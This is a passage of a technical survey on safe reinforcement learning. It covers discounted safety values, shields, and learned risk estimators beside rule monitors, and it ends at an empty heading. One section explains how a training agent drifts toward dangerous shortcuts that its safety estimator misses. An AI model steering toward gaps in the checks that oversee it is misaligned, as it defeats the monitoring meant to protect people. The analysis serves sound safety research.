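We can read γ as the probability that the run continues, in which case the original equation applies. With probability 1 − γ, the run ends now and only the present margin counts.

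Taking a minimum or a maximum never increases the distance between two estimates, and the factor γ then shrinks it. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, the update becomes 0.1 + 0.9 · min{1, V}:

0.5 → 0.55 → 0.595 → …

−3 → −2.6 → −2.24 → …

The distance falls from 3.5 to 3.15 and then to 2.835, and both sequences approach 1. Q-learning uses the right-hand side of the equation as its learning target, replacing max over a of V(s′) with max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

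Fisac and colleagues checked Q-learning's safety values against exact and numerical solutions. They also learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, compared with about six for the grid method. Ganai and colleagues identify the 18-variable system as a jumping half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner.

### Doomed states that score as safe

The discounted equation has a single solution, but it isn't the true safety value. In a chain of states that leads to an unavoidable failure after n steps, suppose the margin is 1 in every state before the failure and −1 at the failure. The true safety value is therefore −1 in every state of the chain.

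Write Vₙ for the discounted value n steps before the failure. At the failure, V₀ = −1. One step earlier, the smaller of 1 and V₀ is V₀, so V₁ = (1 − γ) + γV₀. The same happens at every earlier step:

Vₙ = (1 − γ) + γ · Vₙ₋₁

Subtracting both sides from 1 gives 1 − Vₙ = γ · (1 − Vₙ₋₁). The distance from 1 starts at 2 and shrinks by a factor of γ per step, so:

Vₙ = 1 − 2γⁿ

The value of a doomed state n steps from failure becomes positive, and so counts as safe, once γⁿ falls below one half. With γ = 0.9, this first happens seven steps from failure, where the value is 0.04. With γ = 0.99 it first happens at 69 steps, and with γ = 0.999 at 693.

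The size of the margins also affects the sign of the discounted value. If the margin is m before the failure and −f at the failure, the value n steps before the failure is m − (m + f)γⁿ. Suppose a designer measures distance in metres, so that m = 10, but gives a collision a margin of only −1. With γ = 0.9, even a state one step from an unavoidable collision has a positive value of 0.1. If m = 1 and f = 10 instead, the value is negative up to 22 steps before the failure. Without discounting, the value would be negative in both cases.

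The discount can hide danger even in the braking example, where the danger should be easier to detect because the margin shrinks as the car approaches the obstacle. If the car makes ten decisions per second and brakes fully from 70 metres, the true value is −5, but the discounted value is about 48 with γ = 0.9 and 6 with γ = 0.99. The discounted value turns negative only when γ reaches about 0.996.

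The solution to the discounted equation is never below the true safety value, because the equation mixes the minimum with g(s), which is never smaller than that minimum. An agent that learns this solution exactly raises no false alarms but misses dangers. A designer can compensate by treating every value below some positive threshold as unsafe. With a threshold of 0.5 and γ = 0.9, the alarm in the chain comes 13 steps before the failure instead of six. However, this threshold also flags safe states whose worst margin, even under the best actions, is below 0.5.

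An agent that maximises the discounted value may even choose a path that is certain to fail. Suppose it can enter a narrow corridor, where the margin stays at 0.1 forever, or a wide road, where the margin is 1 but failure is certain after ten steps. With γ = 0.9, the corridor has a value of 0.1 and the road has a value of 0.30, so the agent takes the road.

As γ approaches 1, the discounted value approaches the true one, so engineers often raise γ during training. But a higher γ also weakens the contraction. Seven updates are enough to halve an error in the estimates when γ = 0.9, but it takes 69 when γ = 0.99. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the equation for adding the discount "ad hoc".

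### Discounting the margin itself

El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, analyse an update that keeps the sign. They multiply the margin after t steps by γᵗ before taking the minimum. For the task of avoiding failure, the value is:

W(s) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of γᵗ · g(sₜ) )

If the agent makes decisions at fixed intervals, the matching equation is:

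W(s) = min{ g(s), γ · max over a of W(s′) }

The factor γᵗ is always positive, so a negative margin stays negative however far away it is. In the chain, the discounted margins along the path are 1, γ, γ² and so on, until the failure contributes −γⁿ. This is the minimum, and it is below zero for every n. The update is also a contraction, because γ multiplies the only part that depends on the old estimate.

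El-Hajj and colleagues take their value function from a 2021 paper by Choi and colleagues and add the update and the proof that it converges to that function. Ganai and colleagues attribute an equation of the same form, for nonnegative costs, to 2018 work by Akametalu and colleagues. They also report that Fisac and colleagues proved a tighter contraction for their version, which should let it converge faster.

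W keeps the sign, but over an infinite horizon it can't show how safe a state is. If the agent stays safe forever, γᵗ · g(sₜ) shrinks towards zero as t grows, whatever the margin is. The minimum over an endless run is therefore zero for every state in the safe set, and W is never positive. The parked car with a true margin of 1 gets the same score as a car that is always on the verge of failure. The table compares the values in the chain for γ = 0.9.

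| Steps until certain failure | True safety value | Value with Fisac's discount | Value with a discounted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 5 | −1 | −0.18 | −0.59 |
| 7 | −1 | 0.04 | −0.48 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.76 | −0.12 |
| 50 | −1 | 0.99 | −0.005 |
| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a discounted margin, a state 50 steps from failure scores −0.005 and a safe state scores 0. A neural network that is off by 0.01 can confuse the two. Fisac's discount also leaves only a small gap, between 0.99 and 1. The discounted margin has the advantage that zero is the correct threshold for every state. Fisac's version has no single correct threshold, because a state that scores 0.99 may be doomed or may be safe with a true margin of 0.99.

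A finite horizon makes the safe values positive again. If the value covers only the next 50 steps, the parked car's value is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. This is still small, so the designer needs a larger discount factor or a shorter horizon to separate safe values clearly from zero.

El-Hajj and colleagues tested the infinite-horizon version on a simple model of a car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second, can only steer, and has to stay out of a circle with a radius of 0.5 metres. They trained a neural network for 200,000 steps, using a known model of the car to compute each learning target, and compared the result with an undiscounted solution from a standard numerical solver. The values differed in size, as expected, but the boundaries between safe states and those from which the car can't avoid the circle lined up closely.

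The test was delicate because the paper's margin function is very flat near the circle. With the listed settings, the margin at the centre is only −0.025, so every doomed state has a value between −0.025 and 0. (The listed discount rate and step length imply γ = 0.905, but the paper gives 0.951.) However, the model has only three state variables, so the grid method could solve it anyway. The experiment also does not cover learning from recorded steps without a model of the car.

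### Learning from many steps at once

All the updates so far look one step ahead, so each one carries information about a failure back by only one state. If a robot falls 100 steps after a push, the estimate for the moment of the push may need at least 100 updates before it changes, and every intermediate estimate can add an error. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shortens this chain of updates. Its method estimates the worst safety margin that will occur under a fixed policy, so it evaluates the robot's existing behaviour instead of searching for the safest possible behaviour.

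For each recorded state, the program draws a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ). The learning target is the worst margin over those n steps. With probability δⁿ, the program also includes its current estimate for the state that follows them:

target = min{ g(sₜ), g(sₜ₊₁), …, g(sₜ₊ₙ₋₁), V(sₜ₊ₙ) }

Otherwise it leaves out the last term. The average draw covers 100 steps when λ = 0.99, and the program always looks one step ahead when λ = 0.

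Chen and colleagues prove that the update is a contraction whenever λ and δ are both below 1. Each update multiplies distances by the average value of δⁿ, which is about 0.5 when λ and δ are both 0.99. Fisac's update with γ = 0.99 reduces distances by only 1%. They also prove that the result approaches the policy's undiscounted value as λ approaches 1, even if δ stays the same.

For λ below 1, the result can only overestimate safety, because the program sometimes stops before it reaches the failure. In the chain with margins of 1 and −1, a calculation with λ = δ = 0.99 gives Vₙ = 1 − 2 · 0.99ⁿ · (1 + 0.01n). A doomed state therefore scores as safe if it is 167 or more steps before the failure, compared with 69 or more for Fisac's version with γ = 0.99.

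Chen and colleagues tested the method on a Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 37 degrees of freedom. They trained policies to walk, then recorded runs that each began with a random disturbance. In two of the three simulated tasks, the robot walked on flat or rough ground, and the margin depended on the robot's height and tilt. In the third, it also had to avoid moving obstacles, so the margin included the distance to them. They then applied estimators trained in simulation to a real robot while pushing it or throwing balls at it.

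They compared λ-Reachability with Fisac's one-step update, in which γ rose from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. They also trained a network directly on the worst margin in the rest of each recording. They measured how much of the available warning time the estimator used and how often it scored a state as safe when a violation followed.

| Task | Warning time used: one-step | Warning time used: λ = 0.99 | Warning time used: full recordings | Missed dangers: one-step | Missed dangers: λ = 0.99 | Missed dangers: full recordings |
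|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, flat ground | 22% | 99.98% | 99.99% | 49% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Simulated, rough ground | 22% | 98% | 99% | 60% | 6.5% | 2.7% |
| Simulated, obstacles | 23% | 99% | 99.7% | 60% | 6.1% | 2.1% |
| Real, flat ground | 62% | 81% | 84% | 45% | 20% | 20% |
| Real, obstacles | 14% | 74% | 80% | 72% | 31% | 23% |

Neither measure counts false alarms, so an estimator that always raised the alarm would score perfectly on both. On flat ground, the mean squared error of the predicted margin in simulation fell from 1.04 to 0.09, which is evidence that the estimator was not raising alarms indiscriminately. The evidence is weaker with obstacles, where the error fell only from 0.18 to 0.13.

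The one-step version of λ-Reachability (λ = 0) did almost as badly in simulation as Fisac's update, although it discounts much less. The one-step version missed 47% of dangers on flat ground. Slow learning therefore probably explains more of the gap than the discount does. Chen and colleagues trained their method for 2,000 steps, and a one-step method might catch up with longer training.

Training on full recordings worked at least as well in almost every comparison in the table. Chen and colleagues treat it as an ideal case, because a robot in continuous operation rarely produces complete recordings, and cutting recordings short can bias the labels. Their evaluation has a similar weakness, because they assume that a robot that is safe at the end of a recording stays safe.

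As the theory predicts, more dangers were missed when the current estimate was ignored more often. On simulated flat ground, the share of dangers missed rose from 0.2% with δ = 0.99 to 18% with δ = 0.5. Looking far ahead helped less on the real robot. With λ = 0.5, which looks only two steps ahead on average, the estimator used 84% of the warning time on flat ground and missed 19% of dangers, slightly better than with λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suspect that noisy sensors make long predictions unreliable. They suggest choosing λ so that the average draw matches the usual time from a disturbance to a failure.

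### Emergency steering on a slippery road

In *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) use a learned safety value to train a car. On a slippery road, a car can swerve past an obstacle and then spin, so their safety margin combines two measurements. One is the gap between the car and the obstacle, both treated as rectangles. The other measures whether the car's motion is stable, given its speed and how strongly the front and rear tyres still respond to steering.

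The program divides each measurement by a scaling factor to make them comparable and combines them with a smooth version of the minimum:

g = −(1/κ) · log( exp(−κ · g_gap) + exp(−κ · g_stability) )

The result is always below the smaller of the two margins, by at most log(2)/κ. If both margins are 0.1 and κ = 10, the combined margin is about 0.03. The formula can therefore label a barely safe state as unsafe, but never the reverse.

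Jiang and colleagues learn the safety value from recordings of extreme driving with real vehicles, because letting a car explore such situations would be dangerous. Their learning target has the same form as Fisac's. The maximum over actions is unreliable with recorded data, because the network may give a high value to an action that no driver tried. They therefore use only recorded actions and give more weight to the safer ones. For example, if two equally common actions have values of 1 and −1 and weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the state gets a value of 0.8, which lies between the average of 0 and the maximum of 1.

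The paper's equation also assumes the worst possible disturbance at each step. But the learning target uses only the recorded next state, so the learned value reflects the disturbances the drivers encountered, which may not include the worst ones.

After this stage, a second agent learns to steer in simulation. It drives at a fixed speed on a straight, slippery road with one obstacle. It receives rewards for staying near the centre and reaching the end, and a penalty whenever the learned safety value is negative. The penalty grows with the size of the violation, up to a maximum of 1. Training adjusts the weight of this penalty to keep the discounted total below a limit.

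Jiang and colleagues report that, in simulation and with a real car on slippery roads, the agent reached its goal more often, steered more smoothly and kept larger margins than the baseline methods did.

The design again sums costs, which the safety value was meant to avoid. A positive ceiling on total cost lets the car spend some time outside the learned safe set. The cost also starts late, because an exact safety value would turn negative only once a violation was unavoidable, and Fisac's discount can delay this further. The agent can still learn to avoid such states because a separate network predicts future costs, which raises the predicted cost of earlier actions.

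### Random outcomes and missing margins

A safety value and a risk critic differ most when outcomes are random. Suppose an action has a 99% chance of a worst margin of 1 and a 1% chance of a crash, which has a margin of −1. The safety value averages these to 0.98, which looks safe, while a risk critic directly estimates the 1% chance of a crash.

Averaging also makes the equation for the safety value incorrect. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts Fisac's equation to random systems by averaging over the possible next states. Suppose the present margin is 1 and the next state has a value of 3 or −1 with equal probability. The average next value is 1, so the undiscounted equation gives min{1, 1} = 1. But the worst margin is 1 in half of the runs and −1 in the other half, so its true average is 0.

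Ganai and colleagues warn that the averaged value is of little use for strict constraints, since most states carry some chance of a violation. A designer can assume the worst possible outcome instead of the average, but then a 1% chance of a crash gets the same value as a guaranteed crash.

Another solution is to replace the margin with a label that is 1 in failure states and 0 elsewhere. The value then becomes the probability of failure under the safest policy, and the averaging is correct because a run that has failed cannot get any worse. In a deterministic system, both discounted equations then give the same score as a risk critic, which is γⁿ for a failure n steps away.

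A safety margin contains more information than a label that records only whether a failure occurred. Suppose a robot passes within 2 centimetres of a table edge in every recording but never falls. A risk critic trained on these recordings learns a risk of zero because they contain no failures, while a safety value reflects how close the robot came to the edge. Margins are therefore useful when failures are rare or too costly to collect.

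However, someone has to define the margin. Height and tilt can serve as the margin for a walking robot, and distance can serve for obstacles. It is much harder to say how close a robot hand is to dropping a cube, so a risk critic suits that task better because it needs only a record of the drops.

Like a hand-written rule, a margin can also leave out a hazard. A margin based only on the gap to other cars would miss skids on an empty road. The stability term that Jiang and colleagues add would detect some of them, because the car becomes unstable before it leaves the road.

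## Running a learned estimator beside a rule monitor

A system with both a rule monitor and a learned safety estimator needs a procedure for when they disagree. That procedure determines which errors reach the machine, how often the agent is interrupted and what data it learns from.

### Dividing authority between rule and estimator

The simplest procedure lets either component veto an action, so the agent executes only actions that both allow. A designer can instead use the estimator for early warnings that make the agent more cautious, while the rule still checks every action just before execution. Some designs let the estimator relax the rule when the estimator scores a blocked action as low-risk.

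An early warning from the estimator can help even when the rule's formula is wrong. The gap rule in the braking example, with T_min = 2 seconds and d_min = 5 metres, triggers too late above about 26 metres per second. Suppose the car approaches the obstacle at 30 metres per second and the estimator raises an alarm at 100 metres. Slowing to 25 metres per second takes about 23 metres, which leaves a gap of 77 metres. At the new speed the rule triggers at 55 metres and the car needs 52 metres to stop, so it can stop in time.

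Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *NEXUS*, let a learned score relax the rules for software agents that use tools such as files and databases. The agent submits a plan before it acts. Nine rules check the plan, an inspector scans it for items such as passwords, and a logistic regression gives it a risk score between 0 and 1. The system then decides as follows:

- If the plan has two or more critical violations, the system blocks it.
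- If it has exactly one, the system blocks it when the score is at least 0.75 and otherwise asks the user to confirm.
- If it has only less serious violations, the system asks for confirmation or a revised plan, depending on their severity.
- If no rule fires, the system asks for confirmation when the score is at least 0.70 and otherwise allows the plan.

A low score can therefore change a block into a request for the user's approval, but never into automatic permission. Protection then depends on the user, who may start approving requests out of habit if most are harmless.

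### How an extra veto can reduce safety

If the estimator can only add vetoes, the agent chooses from R(s) ∩ E(s), where R(s) is the set of actions that the rule allows in state s and E(s) is the set that the estimator allows. Every action in this intersection passes the rule, but the intersection may be empty.

Suppose a car can brake, keep its speed or change lane, and the rule allows only braking. A lorry is close behind, so the estimator puts the risk of braking slightly above its threshold and vetoes it, which leaves no permitted action. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) uses a default action in such cases, while SQRL takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. If that action is a lane change that the rule had blocked, the estimator in effect overrides the rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), the agent submits a ranked list of actions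 and the shield executes the first safe one, so it needs a fallback only when every action on the list is unsafe.

According to *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022), formally verified shields require that the system start in a state with a verified safe action and that each verified action lead only to states that also have one. A veto from the learned estimator can violate this condition by removing the only verified action. The designer can prevent this by not allowing the estimator to veto the rule monitor's fallback action.

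Even then, vetoes can steer the system into states that the rule handles badly. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 metres per second, 300 metres from a stationary obstacle, with another car close behind. The estimator vetoes every action except accelerating because the others risk a rear-end collision, and the car speeds up to 35 metres per second. The gap rule allows this because the obstacle is still far away. The rule would have triggered in time at the original speed, but at 35 metres per second it triggers 75 metres from the obstacle and the car needs 102 metres to stop.

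A veto-only estimator therefore preserves the rule's protection only if the rule's fallback always remains available and the rule is correct in every state the vetoes lead to. A verified shield meets the second requirement as long as its model of the environment is correct, but a simple gap rule does not.

### When both miss the same danger

Suppose the rule misses 5% of dangers and the estimator misses 10%. With vetoes from either side, a danger gets through only if both miss it:

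P(both miss) = P(rule misses) × P(estimator misses, given that the rule missed)

If the errors are independent, the second factor is 10% and the result is 0.5%. If the estimator misses every danger that the rule misses, the factor is 100% and the result is 5%, no better than the rule alone. If the estimator can lift any block, a danger is stopped only when both detect it:

| Arrangement | No shared misses | Independent misses | Greatest possible overlap |
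|---|---|---|---|
| Either may veto | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Estimator may lift any block | 15% | 14.5% | 10% |

Independence is a strong assumption. An estimator that learned from the rule's labels probably misses many of the same dangers as the rule, and two components that read the same sensor fail together when that sensor fails. Suppose a sensor fault hides 4% of all dangers from both, and their other errors are independent. If their total miss rates are still 5% and 10%, both components miss the same 4.1% of dangers, approximately, which is about eight times the 0.5% expected if all their errors were independent.

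A designer can measure the overlap by testing the estimator on the dangers the rule missed. This requires a large test set, since the rule would miss only about 50 of 1,000 dangers.

Requiring strict agreement between two learned estimators reduced wrong approvals in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026). The robot tries to stop, but switches to a falling policy unless both estimators predict success. In tests on 797 real failures, the pair wrongly approved 82 when it used only one step of its prediction window, and 31 (3.9%) in its strictest version. Both estimators predict the same outcome for the same robot, so the result does not show how much a rule and an estimator would overlap.

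### Most alarms are false when danger is rare

When dangerous states are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most of an estimator's alarms false. If one state in 10,000 is dangerous, a million states contain 100 dangerous ones. An estimator that detects 90% of dangerous states and raises a false alarm in 1% of safe ones would detect 90 of the 100 and raise 9,999 false alarms in the other 999,900 states. Only 90 of its 10,089 alarms, or 0.9%, would be true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.009%.

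Adding this estimator to a rule that already catches 95 of the 100 dangers looks even less worthwhile. If its errors are independent of the rule's, the estimator catches 4.5 of the remaining five and raises more than 2,000 false alarms for each. If it misses the same dangers as the rule, it adds only false alarms.

Whether the false alarms are acceptable depends on what the car does after an alarm. Across all its alarms, the estimator raises 111 false ones for each true one, so acting on them is worthwhile only if preventing one danger does more good than 111 needless interventions do harm. That may be true if the car slows slightly, but hard braking in traffic creates new risks.

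The designer can also require two alarms in a row. If errors at successive steps were independent, this would reduce detection to 81% and false alarms to 0.01%, and about 45% of the remaining alarms would be true. But successive states are similar, so an estimator that wrongly flags one will often wrongly flag the next. The second check also delays the response by a step.

Published false-alarm rates can be much higher than 1%. *DreamGuard* (2026), a learned guardrail for software agents, reports a false-alarm rate of 9.8% and describes it as low. If one run in 100 were dangerous, a guardrail with that rate would raise about 970 false alarms in 10,000 runs. Even if it caught all 100 dangerous runs, fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct.

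### SMARLA's predictions for trained agents

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, built an estimator that monitors a trained agent's Q-values instead of the environment. It divides each Q-value by a fixed bucket size, rounds up, and groups states with the same rounded values for every action into one abstract state. In the highway task, this reduces 115,730 recorded states to 136 abstract ones.

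A random forest then predicts whether the run will end in a violation. It averages the predictions of a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Its input lists the abstract states that have appeared so far, but not their order. The team trained it on 2,200 runs in each of two simple control tasks and on 4,000 highway runs, then tested it on 1,000 new runs per task.

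In Cart-Pole, a violation means the cart leaves its track. In Mountain-Car, where a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, it means the car crosses the left border. In the highway environment, it means a collision.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations predicted | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms (rate) | 11 (1%) | 2 (0.2%) | 46 (4.8%) |
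| Share of alarms that were true | 90% | 99% | 47% |
| Average step of the alarm | 41 | 21 | 4 |
| Average steps left before the violation | 104 | 74 | 3 |

The third row is calculated from the first two. It depends heavily on the agents' failure rate, which was 6% to 13% of runs. If the highway agent crashed in only one run in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.4% of alarms would be true.

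The system raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the predicted probability reaches 50%. Using the lower end instead cuts false alarms in Cart-Pole from 11 to none, but delays the average alarm from step 41 to step 57. On the highway, it cuts false alarms only from 46 to 38, so most of those errors are not borderline cases.

The interval measures how precisely the program has averaged its trees, not how likely the forest is to be wrong. Its width is the spread of the trees' predictions divided by the square root of the number of trees, so adding trees narrows it even if the training data stay the same.

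Zolfagharian and colleagues let every run continue after the alarm, which let them tell true alarms from false ones. The experiment therefore does not test whether a fallback could have prevented the violations. On the highway, some alarms came one step before the collision.

### Safe exploration with a learned fallback

An early alarm helps little if the fallback fails. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert, 2025) tested a learned estimator with a learned safety policy as its fallback. In the test, a cart had to move to requested positions while balancing a pole, and leaving the track or tilting the pole too far counted as a mistake.

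The team first trained the safety policy for 2 million steps in simulation, where mistakes were harmless. Several critics learned to predict how many steps this policy would need to return the cart to a calm, upright state. The team then kept the safety policy and its critics fixed while training a second policy to reach the requested positions.

During this stage, the safety policy takes over when the predicted recovery time, based on the worst 10% of predicted outcomes, exceeds 70 steps. It hands control back only when the other policy's action has a predicted recovery time below 30 steps. A separate critic estimates the worst safety margin and can also trigger a takeover.

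The researchers trained four safety policies that differed only in their random seeds and ran the exploration stage three times with each. One safety policy led to no mistakes in any of its three runs of 500,000 steps, while the worst led to more than 25. A designer who had trained and tested only the best one would have seen no sign that the method could fail.

Every failure with the cart happened while the safety policy was in control, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. Before a typical failure, the critics' estimates differed greatly, which suggests that the safety policy had been trained on few similar states. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose using this disagreement in the decision to switch. Judging that idea would also require knowing how often the critics disagree when no failure follows.

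When the safety policy took over at 30 steps instead of 70, no run had a mistake, but the cart reached few of the requested positions. With the original thresholds it reached about 70%, compared with 98% for an unprotected agent. For a simulated drone, by contrast, the safest setup used the same threshold for taking over and handing back control. The thresholds therefore need tuning for each machine, which is hard to do safely on the machine itself.

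### Overrides remove the evidence

Overrides also affect what the estimator can learn later. In the earlier calculation, 90 of the 10,089 alarms were true. If the fallback prevents every accident, the logs will contain 10,089 overrides and no harm, with nothing to distinguish the 90 true alarms from the false ones.

A program can label these records in several ways, all of them flawed. If it labels them by outcome, every flagged state is marked "safe", and a retrained estimator unlearns the 90 real dangers. That estimator may still learn the ten dangers it originally missed, because those can cause accidents and enter the data with correct labels. If the program labels every override "dangerous", it mislabels the 9,999 false alarms. If it discards the overridden steps, the estimator learns nothing new about flagged states.

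Where accidents are tolerable, which rules out public roads, the designer can let a random share of alarms pass without an override. If one alarm in 20 passes, about 500 flagged states get a true label, and four or five of them lead to accidents. Each of these records gets a weight of 20 in training to account for the overridden alarms.

*StepSafe* (2026) trained a monitor on violations alone, and the usefulness score of the guarded system fell from 79.1 to 77.1. Such training teaches the monitor when to intervene but not when to hold back. Training it on its own false alarms as well raised the score to 80.0, but this required knowing which runs were safe.

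### The agent learns what gets through

An estimator's miss rate in a test may not apply to an agent that trains against it. Suppose there are 1,000 dangerous, time-saving shortcuts and the estimator misses 100 of them, so an agent that tries shortcuts at random gets past it 10% of the time. Only those 100 shortcuts save the agent time, so training raises their values. As the agent stops trying the other 900, the estimator's miss rate on the shortcuts the agent still tries rises towards 100%.

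Adding a rule with independent errors leaves fewer gaps but does not stop this process. If the rule misses 5% of the shortcuts, about five pass both checks, and an agent with enough training can find them. The 0.5% figure applies to dangers that arise by chance, not to ones the agent has a reason to choose.

However, a penalty for accidents can teach the agent to avoid dangers that pass both checks, because the agent experiences their consequences. This works best if accidents are frequent enough for the agent to learn from them. If a shortcut leads to a crash once in 10,000 attempts, the agent may collect the reward thousands of times before its first penalty.

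*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) describes a related problem early in training. If an inaccurate shield lets unsafe actions through at first, the agent can get stuck proposing them because they earned high rewards, even after the shield improves. How easily it stops depends on what it learns when the shield blocks a proposal.

### Should the proposed or the executed action get the credit?

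When a shield replaces an action, the learner could assign the outcome to the action the agent proposed or the one the shield executed. Suppose accelerating has a Q-value of 8 and braking has one of 4. The agent proposes accelerating, but the shield brakes instead. The reward is 1, the best next value is 5 and γ = 0.9, so the learning target is 5.5. The table shows the values after repeated updates towards that target, with a penalty of 3 where one applies.

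| What the learner updates | Accelerate | Brake | Next proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 5.5 | 4 | Accelerate |
| Executed action | 8 | 5.5 | Accelerate |
| Proposed action, with a penalty | 2.5 | 4 | Brake |
| Both, with a penalty on the proposed action | 2.5 | 5.5 | Brake |
| Both, with zero for the proposed action | 0 | 5.5 | Brake |

Recovery RL credits the outcome to the proposed action. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that if the learner credited the executed action instead, the task policy would not connect its proposal with what followed and might keep proposing the same action. In the second row, for example, accelerating keeps its old value of 8. Relabelling the executed action as the proposed one treats the shield as part of the environment, where choosing "accelerate" results in braking.

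Goodall and Belardinelli object that this does not solve the problem. In the first row, accelerating still has the higher value because it gets credit for the shield's braking. That is harmless while the shield works, but if someone switches the shield off or the estimator misses the danger, the car accelerates. Goodall and Belardinelli therefore give the blocked action a value of zero and credit the executed one.

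Zero is a suitable value for blocked actions only if rewards are never negative, as the convergence proof assumes. The highway rewards range from −3 to 0, so zero is the highest possible value and the agent would prefer blocked actions to all others. A designer would have to shift the rewards or use a lower value.

In Goodall and Belardinelli's tests on small environments, their method met its safety target in almost all cases, while Recovery RL and the other methods were less consistent. The comparison does not settle the dispute over credit, because their method also estimates risk differently. It estimates the risk if the safety policy takes over after the proposed action, whereas Recovery RL estimates risk under the mixture of both policies.

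Other researchers also disagree about whether to credit the proposed action or the executed one. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues store the executed action, whichever policy chose it. Krasowski and colleagues list earlier methods that credit the proposed action, with or without a penalty, and others that credit the executed one. They note that the choice also depends on the learning algorithm. Some algorithms assume that their data come from the current policy, which favours the proposed action, while Q-learning can learn from any action and so can use the executed one. In their own experiments on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, adding a penalty for each intervention improved performance.

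*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested what agents had learned by removing the shield after training. Agents that had learned nothing from blocked actions committed more violations than agents trained without any shield. When each blocked action earned a reward of −100, violations fell significantly. An agent that will always have a shield may not need to learn to avoid blocked actions, but doing so protects it from dangers that the shield later fails to catch.

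An action mask largely avoids the dispute for agents with a short list of actions, because the agent chooses only among allowed actions and always executes its choice. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the learning target must then also use only allowed actions in the next state. Otherwise, a forbidden action's high value can make the state before it look attractive.

### Measurements of rules, estimators and combinations

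In experiments from 2026, the benefit of adding a learned component to rules ranged from large to none. Hossain and colleagues compared rules alone with rules plus the risk score. They measured detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of dangers caught with the share of alarms that are true and has a maximum of 1.

| Test | Rules alone | Rules and risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection, synthetic plans (F1) | 0.949 | 0.949 |
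| Correct choice of response, synthetic plans | 37% | 64% |
| Detection, R-Judge (F1) | 0.849 | 0.861 |
| Detection, AgentHarm (F1) | 0.591 | 0.591 |

The score was useful mainly for deciding whether to block a plan with a single critical violation or ask the user to confirm it. It did not improve detection on the synthetic plans. The small gain on R-Judge, an external set of recorded agent runs, is within the margin of error, and Hossain and colleagues link part of it to an additional rule. On AgentHarm, harmful and harmless requests often lead to the same tool calls. The rules and the score both use the plan, which does not reveal the user's intent, so they miss the same dangers.

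*REINS* (2026) combines a learned model of traffic with rules written by a language model, and in simulated driving, changing either part increased collisions. Replacing the learned model with the assumption that every vehicle keeps its present velocity raised collisions by 49% on a highway and 48% at an intersection. Keeping the learned model but using hand-written rules nearly doubled collisions. That version was still safer than every comparable planner without the surrounding safety system.

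*LabGuard* (2026) tested the modules of a laboratory robot's safety system separately on a difficult pouring task. The robot succeeded in 10% of attempts with no modules and 40% with all of them, while its violation rate fell from 2.8 to 0.6. No single module raised success above 30%. Risk scoring alone did not raise it at all, although the scores helped distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones.

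A combination can also do worse than one of its parts. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies agents whose environment changes while they learn. It combines a shield with a training objective modified to limit how fast the agent has to adapt. The combination was safest just after the environment changed, but the shield alone had a lower peak risk and fewer violations later.

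## When learning converges

Q-learning converges if repeated updates bring its value estimates ever closer to final values. A safety estimator can disrupt this by changing the learning target or the set of actions the agent may take. An estimator that stays fixed throughout training does not disrupt convergence, but one that is still learning is harder to handle, especially if its estimates depend on the agent's behaviour.

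### A fixed estimator

With a table of values and bounded rewards, Q-learning converges to the optimal values with probability one under two conditions. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often, and the step sizes α₁, α₂, … (the learning rates of successive updates) must satisfy the Robbins–Monro conditions:

Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The infinite sum lets the updates correct any starting error. With step sizes of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, whose sum is finite, half of the starting error would remain forever. The finite sum of squares lets random noise average out. With a constant step size of 0.1, an estimate of a target that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 keeps fluctuating by about 0.23. Step sizes of 1/n satisfy both conditions.

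Subtracting a penalty λF(s′), where F is a fixed estimator, only changes the agent's reward, so the guarantee still holds even if F is wrong. But if F depends on a longer history, as a recurrent network does, the state must include that history. The condition on visits also requires the agent to keep taking dangerous actions for as long as it learns.

A fixed mask avoids that problem because the agent only has to try the allowed actions. The maximum in the learning target is then over fewer actions, but the update is still a contraction as long as every state has at least one allowed action.

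*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* extends the argument to shields that replace actions. The shield and the environment form one larger Markov decision process, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one. If the agent proposes only unsafe actions, the shield may pick the replacement at random, but the probabilities must stay fixed. A recovery policy that keeps learning during the task, as in Recovery RL, breaks this condition.

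*Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight* (2026) uses tabular Q-learning with a mask to control a simulated aircraft. The same mask limits both the choice of actions and the learning target. To avoid jerky control, the program also favors commands close to the last one, but the learning target doesn't include this preference. The values can still converge, but to those of a controller that can jump to any allowed command without favoring small changes.

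### An estimator that settles on its own

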